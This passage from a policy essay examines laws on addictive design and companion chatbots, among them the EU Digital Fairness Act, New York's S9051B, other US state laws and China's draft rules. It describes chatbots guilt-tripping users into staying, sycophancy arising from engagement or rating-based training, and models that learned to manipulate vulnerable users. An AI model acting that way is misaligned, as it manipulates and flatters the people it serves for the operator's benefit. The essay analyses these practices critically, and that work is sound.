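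The rulings on personalised feeds give the company less support than Fentonmiller suggests. The majority in *Moody* discussed platforms that enforce their own content standards, and expressly left open the position of feeds that "respond solely to how users act online". In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block, as a whole, a California law's restrictions on such feeds for minors. It reasoned that a feed which merely gives people what their behaviour suggests they want probably expresses no message of the platform's own. Whether a particular feed expresses such a message depends on how it works, and a company's claim to be editing its feed is weaker the more purely the feed follows engagement.

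A similar argument might apply to chatbots. Megan Garcia, whose fourteen-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations on Character.AI, sued the company, which asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused, writing that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question in that case.

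Basing a law on Judge Conway's remark would be unwise. Chatbots explain medicine, argue about politics and help people write novels, and a government that could regulate all of this in the same way as defective products would have an alarming amount of power. "I'll be lonely" could also be a line of dialogue in a story, and the user may have a right to read it even if it was selected using a reward model.

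A safer reply is to accept that chatbots produce speech and rely on the listener's choice. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them advertisements they considered sexually provocative. The company's right to speak did not include a right to keep speaking to someone who had told it to stop. Typing "goodnight" is a similar instruction. A rule requiring the app to respect it would still let the companion be sad, clingy or dramatic at other times, and users who enjoy being begged to stay could turn that feature back on.

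Regulators can also leave aside what a system says and restrict what a company may train it to maximise. Such a rule would govern a business decision made before there is any message to censor. The company could still object, as Fentonmiller would, that choosing an objective is an editorial decision. A court might agree if the objective expressed a view about what is worth reading, but it is harder to see what view a company expresses by training its system to maximise the time people spend using it.

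## Rules on addictive design and companion chatbots

Legislators can avoid defining manipulation by listing the specific features a law restricts. An inspector can check whether an app plays the next video automatically, or responds to "goodnight" with a message meant to make the user feel guilty, without deciding whether the app deceived, pressured or tempted the user. But a list covers only the tactics its drafters thought of. The European Commission and many US states have taken this approach, and several of the features they list work even on people who know how they are being influenced.

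### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which each of the 27 member states has had to write into its own law, and move its substance into a regulation that applies directly. A new chapter would add nearly twenty duties for digital products. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so the text could change considerably. Companies would have to comply twelve months after the act entered into force.

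Article 10 would forbid traders to run an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The wording comes from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would also cover services that aren't online platforms, such as a companion app. A regulator who relied on it would still have to argue about what "manipulate" means, but an annex also lists ten practices that are unfair in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that these include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing something, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Only the fake notifications have to deceive anyone, since the other two practices work by openly wearing people down.

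When a companion chatbot says "You're leaving already? I'll be lonely", the message is an attempt to make the user reverse their decision to leave. The app's makers could argue that the message appears only once a night, and that a line of dialogue isn't part of an interface. The first argument would sound weak if the message came every night. A court's response to the second is harder to predict, because the conversation is most of what a chatbot's user sees.

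Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. Reports on a draft, summarised in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), described these interactions as simulated relationships that encourage people to keep talking. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that this proposal and the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

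For adult users, the main duty under Article 17 is to provide an off switch. A company that didn't provide one would automatically be acting unfairly, so a regulator wouldn't have to show that the feature had changed anyone's behaviour. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Two definitions also matter for companion apps. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". The law could therefore protect a user's decision about whether to keep chatting at midnight, even though no money changes hands. People could also count as vulnerable because of a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair their judgement. A recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary loneliness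 probably wouldn't.

### Whether an off switch is enough

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), complains that companies design, test and profit from these features, yet the proposal leaves each user to find the setting that turns them off. The Commission considered making companies disable the features by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, gave as a further reason that many adults like some of these features, such as the streaks that help them exercise or learn a language (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*).

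Virkkunen has a point about streaks. Graff's Alice, who never gets round to her French, might be glad of an app that counted the days she had practised. But she could choose to turn that feature on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 users would on reflection want autoplay off and 40 would want it on, but only a quarter of each group ever change the setting. If autoplay starts on, 45 people keep a feature they don't want. If it starts off, 30 people go without a feature they would like. Starting with autoplay off also leads to errors that are easier to correct, because the company has good reason to tell those 30 people about the setting and little reason to tell the 45.

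Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, fears that the off switch will become another "stupid cookie banner". That objection applies at least as well to having these features off by default. Websites show cookie banners because EU law requires consent before they track people, and a company that needed consent before turning on autoplay would have a similar reason to keep asking. An off-by-default rule would therefore also need a rule against nagging. The ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision might be enough, and Article 29 would prohibit designs that undermine the new duties, which should cover hiding the switch.

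Most people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment couldn't immediately override the limits they had set. Under either default, a switch that users can immediately flip back is a weaker tool than such a limit. The law could require that turning a feature off takes effect at once and turning it back on takes effect the next morning.

With a companion chatbot, the simulated relationship is the product. If the only setting turns the relationship off altogether, people who want company will keep it on and get the guilt trips too. A more useful setting would keep the companion's character and memory but stop it from pleading with users when they say goodbye.

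Companies may also use the switch as a defence. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether a feature could still break the general ban on manipulative design if users can turn it off, and wants the text to settle this. Someone who holds the hidden-influence view might see little wrong with a feature that has a prominent switch, since users can see what it does and refuse it. But if manipulation can be open, the fact that someone never used the switch doesn't show that they welcomed what the app did to them.

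### Cases against platforms

The Commission can already act against the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, which requires them to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to stop running a programme in the EU that rewarded people with points for watching videos. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system broke the Act. It thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that TikTok would have to change the basic design of the service.

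The finding is preliminary, and TikTok can contest it. But in early November the Commission again criticised TikTok's recommender system as harmful. According to Ströbele Romero, EDRi's Domínguez de Olazábal asked why similar practices elsewhere in the digital economy should escape equally clear rules.

In the United States, the most important recent result came from a personal injury lawsuit. K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. She had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a teenager, and later suffered from depression and body dysmorphia. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable, with damages of $6 million. Her lawyers attacked the products' design rather than particular posts. 张 reports that their evidence included an internal Meta discussion from 2015 about using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to keep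 them on its services.

A claim like this doesn't depend on any definition of manipulation or on what K.G.M. believed about the apps. It resembles Graff's view, which treats the wrong as a kind of negligence. But an injury claim requires a serious injury traceable to the product. A user who loses forty minutes of sleep has no such claim, even if millions of others lose the same amount.

In larger claims that are still pending, California, Colorado and two other states accuse Meta of deliberately making Facebook and Instagram addictive for minors and hiding the effects. They are seeking $1.4 trillion.

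### Companion-chatbot laws in twelve US states

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the others take effect in 2027. The table is based on the comparison in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

| Provision | States |
|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | All twelve |
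| Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help | All twelve |
| Take extra precautions for minors | All except New York and Rhode Island |
| Prevent the chatbot from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age | Washington |
| Make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages | Colorado, and Georgia where sexual content is a risk |
| Don't offer minors a chatbot that could foreseeably harm them in specified ways | Connecticut |

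The universal notice addresses a false belief that few users hold. New York's 2025 law also requires a reminder every three hours (WSHU, 2025). The user in the "goodnight" example stayed for only forty minutes, so they would not have seen one. The evidence that such reminders protect people is also weak.

The precautions for minors go further. They vary, but generally require reasonable measures against features that maximise engagement, such as points and rewards, and against emotional manipulation and dependency. Washington's law comes closest to the "goodnight" example. It requires operators to guard against techniques such as simulating loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to end a conversation. A company can't defend itself by showing that the minor knew the loneliness was simulated.

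### New York's list of unsafe features

New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B. From 1 January 2027, operators may not offer people under 18 any of twelve kinds of chatbot feature. The statute, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers generative AI systems that hold a continuing, adaptive conversation. This includes general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps, but not systems limited to purposes such as customer service.

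The table sorts the twelve features by what they rely on. The letters are those of the statute.

| What the feature relies on | Restricted features |
|---|---|
| A false belief | Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature (g) |
| Sometimes a false belief, but it can also work on someone who knows | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions (a); implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user (b); flattery or sycophancy (d); other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general adds them by regulation (h) |
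| Nothing the user has to be ignorant of | Personal opinions and emotional appeals (c); unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions (e); using health or personal information from an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago (f); encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help (j); optimising engagement in ways that override safety guardrails (k) |
| Harmful content, whatever the user believes | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse (i); sexually explicit material (l) |

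Only one of the twelve always depends on deception, and most of the rest concern attachment. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside, so that guilt will keep the users talking.

If the user at midnight were sixteen, the message "I'll be lonely" would break at least two of the law's rules, because it suggests a human emotion and makes an emotional appeal. Neither rule depends on what the user believes, so the makers' honest notice would be no defence. But the list doesn't clearly cover "I want to say one more thing", the message that kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. That message works mainly through curiosity, and the attorney general can add to the list only features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

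The law may also forbid helpful features. A companion chatbot that reminds a sixteen-year-old about interview questions from an earlier session is probably using personal information that the law no longer allows it to use. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that Brinsa cites, gives a more worrying example. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it, the chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier message. The think tank is also unsure whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" would count as encouragement or as illegal flattery.

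The statute applies to features that produce such output "at any point" in a conversation, so it is unclear whether one unexpected sentence would be enough to violate it. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, instead generally requires operators to take reasonable measures, assess the risks and submit to independent audits. This seems fairer for software whose output nobody can fully predict. Repeated guilt trips would still be good evidence that the measures weren't reasonable.

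The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the bill "imposes strict liability on non-deceptive conduct". That version did cover non-deceptive conduct, and supporters should readily admit this, since a child can become attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is. The objection to strict liability is stronger, because a company could be punished even if it had tried hard to prevent the message in question.

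The rules also affect adults, because an operator may provide the restricted features only after using an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor. A user's own statement that they are over 18 doesn't count. Adults who choose not to prove their age get the version for children. The chatbot could therefore guilt-trip the user at midnight only if that user had passed an age check.

### China's draft rules

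In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personalities and engage people emotionally. Part of the draft resembled the American laws. Providers would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor.

Two other provisions went further, because they also protected adults. Companionship services would have to offer an easy way to leave and stop promptly when a user asked to, whether by pressing a button or typing a keyword. This comes close to requiring the app to end the conversation when a user says "goodnight". Providers also could not make it a design goal to replace people's social lives, control their psychology or induce dependence. This rule is harder to enforce, because a company can aim for longer conversations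 without stating dependence as a goal.

### The measures sorted by remedy

Some measures in this table are in force, and others are proposals or drafts. The last column covers the case of an adult who has read the makers' notice and passed any age check.

| Remedy | Measures | Likely effect on the user at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | AI notices in all twelve state laws; New York's three-hour reminders | Little, because the user already knows |
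| Switch off | Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act | Helps if the switch is narrow and the user has set it beforehand |
| Ban a tactic for everyone | Article 10 and its blacklist; Washington's rule against claiming to be human; China's draft rule on leaving | The blacklist might stop the message, and the Chinese rule probably would |
| Protect minors only | S9051B; the KIDS Act; the extra precautions in ten state laws | None |
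| Change what the system is optimised for | The Commission's demands on TikTok's recommender; China's draft rule on design goals; item (k) of S9051B, for minors | Could prevent the message and its substitutes, if anyone applied it to companion apps |

Most of the firm bans on open tactics protect only minors. The KIDS Act would ban for children the features that the Digital Fairness Act only lets adults turn off. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) reports that the KIDS Act would also require AI companions open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Eight states made the same division when they sued OpenAI in October 2026, saying that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

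Legislators thus tend to treat adults roughly as the hidden-influence view would, as people who can look after themselves once they have the facts. There are good reasons to be stricter about children, but the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were all adults, and many had trouble limiting their use. The Digital Fairness Act is also inconsistent about adults. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, notes that it would protect some vulnerable adults from harmful personalised prices but let companies keep selling them loot boxes, which are paid random rewards in games.

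### Duties of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would cover tactics that nobody has listed. Doctors and lawyers may not use what they learn about their patients and clients against them, and the legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding sensitive information about people should have similar obligations. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a broader duty not to design products or use data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust the company.

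A duty of loyalty suits companion apps better than most products, because their makers invite users to confide in the companion as a friend. A loyal friend who knew you felt guilty about leaving a sick parent alone wouldn't use that guilt to keep you talking. The duty would also cover a companion's "one more thing" if it held the user back for the company's benefit, and it would allow the peanut warning that S9051B may forbid.

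In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal, arguing that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. If the company earns money from users' attention, they argued, it can't be loyal to both users and shareholders. This is a serious problem if companies interpret the duty for themselves, but less of one if the duty is in statute, because directors have to obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable.

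Consent is another difficulty. A client who understands a lawyer's conflict of interest can often agree to it, so the companion app's makers might argue that anyone who read their notice and kept using the app had agreed to their conflict of interest. A useful duty would have to limit such agreements. It would also need a standard for users' interests. Users' own considered judgement seems the best standard, because a company that decided for itself what was good for people could justify almost anything.

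European groups have proposed related duties. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the consumer federation BEUC, calls for fairness by design and by default. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) proposes presuming addictive design unfair when it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling. This presumption is more practical than an appeal to loyalty alone, because the company, which has the records, would have to show that its design was fair.

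### Limits on the objective

Rules about particular features don't change a company's aim. DSA Observatory (2026) argues that rules about individual decisions can't deal with addictive design by themselves, because it steers people's behaviour and goals over time. If training still rewards longer conversations, it is likely to produce a replacement for any tactic that the law removes.

Item (k) of S9051B restricts optimisation only where it overrides safety guardrails. A company whose guardrails didn't mention guilt could therefore keep training for longer conversations. The European Parliament went further in a non-binding resolution, asking the Commission to propose a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors, according to Digital Fairness Act Newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*.

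An obvious alternative for a social feed is to show the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users liked engagement-ranked tweets only very slightly more than the newest ones, so many people might not miss the ranking much. But a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often.

A chatbot's replies have no natural order to fall back on, as a feed does with chronological order. A company that couldn't train its chatbot on time spent or messages sent might train it on thumbs-up ratings instead, and those may have helped to make GPT-4o so sycophantic. A ban on one measure is therefore about as easy to get around as a ban on one tactic.

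A regulator could instead limit the result, such as the share of users who regret staying. In the invented example of three farewell messages, that share was 1 per cent for "Sleep well", 4 per cent for the interview question and 15 per cent for the guilt trip. Suppose the law barred a company from keeping any type of reply that raises the share by more than five percentage points over a neutral reply. The interview question would pass and the guilt trip would fail. The rule would also cover techniques that legislators had not foreseen, such as "One more thing", if enough users regretted staying for them.

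Somebody independent would have to run the survey, because companies would have an incentive to word it so that few people admitted to regret. The auditors would also need to look at vulnerable users separately. The models that Williams and colleagues trained manipulated only the 2 per cent of users on whom manipulation worked, and an average could hide harm to so small a group. Surveys of regret also miss harms that people don't notice. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, for example, trusted the flattering replies more. A limit of this kind would therefore do more to reduce the time people regret losing than to reduce bad advice.

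### The objection from paternalism

Critics of these laws can object that a government should not decide how adults spend their free time. The objection has some force against a complete ban on features that many people enjoy. A Dutch member of parliament has proposed banning harmful addictive features on all digital platforms, according to Euronews' *Dutch MP proposes ban on digital's 'harmful addictive design features'* (2026). A ban on every feature that makes an app hard to put down would also cover Alice's streak and digital cliffhangers.

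The objection that such rules are paternalistic has much less force against an off switch, which gives people another choice. The economist Colin Camerer and four co-authors suggested in 2003 that governments should look for rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little harm to everyone else. An off switch fits that description, as does a rule against chatbots pleading with people to stay after they have said goodbye, provided that users who enjoy the pleading can turn it back on. Such a rule doesn't limit how long people can use a chatbot, and it makes it easier for them to leave when they have said they want to.

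Supporters can add that people have asked for rules. In the Commission's public consultation, 72 per cent of respondents wanted new binding rules, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. Of those who wanted the EU to act on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred such features to be off until the consumer turns them on. These figures are weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks, because people who answer consultations have usually made up their minds. A majority can also be paternalistic towards a minority, so supporters have to show that the rules take little away from people who like the features.

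### Cost and overlapping laws

The Commission's impact assessment puts the recurring cost of complying with the Digital Fairness Act at €678 million a year and the benefits to consumers, including the value of time they would no longer lose, at €13.7 billion. The benefits are about twenty times the cost, but the figures cover the whole proposal, much of which concerns subscriptions, unfair pricing and other matters, so they don't show that the off switch alone would be worth having. The compliance costs also exclude any income that companies would lose if people used their products less. Some of that loss is the purpose of the law, but some could fall on users if companies replaced advertising with subscriptions.

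CCIA Europe (2025), an association of technology companies, argued that EU consumer law was already comprehensive and that new rules on addictive design should not duplicate it. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but replies that such design has spread anyway because regulators have had to prove unfairness through complicated assessments. That is a good argument for a blacklist. The industry still has a point about overlap, since one companion app may have to comply with the AI Act, the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, each with its own tests. The Commission could help by clarifying that a single well-designed switch satisfies every rule that requires a switch.

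In the United States, differences between states are a bigger problem. The Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*. A company operating in both New York and California has to avoid the forbidden output in one state and document reasonable measures in the other. Large companies can pay lawyers to work out how to comply with both, but a small developer with a homework assistant may keep minors off it. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says S9051B could force companies to restrict tutoring tools.

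A federal law could replace the patchwork of state laws, but Congress has done little so far. Connecticut restricts what a chatbot is capable of, California relies on audits, and New York bans specific features. Until Congress acts, researchers with access to anonymised records from all three states could compare these approaches by measuring how long teenagers kept chatting after saying goodnight.
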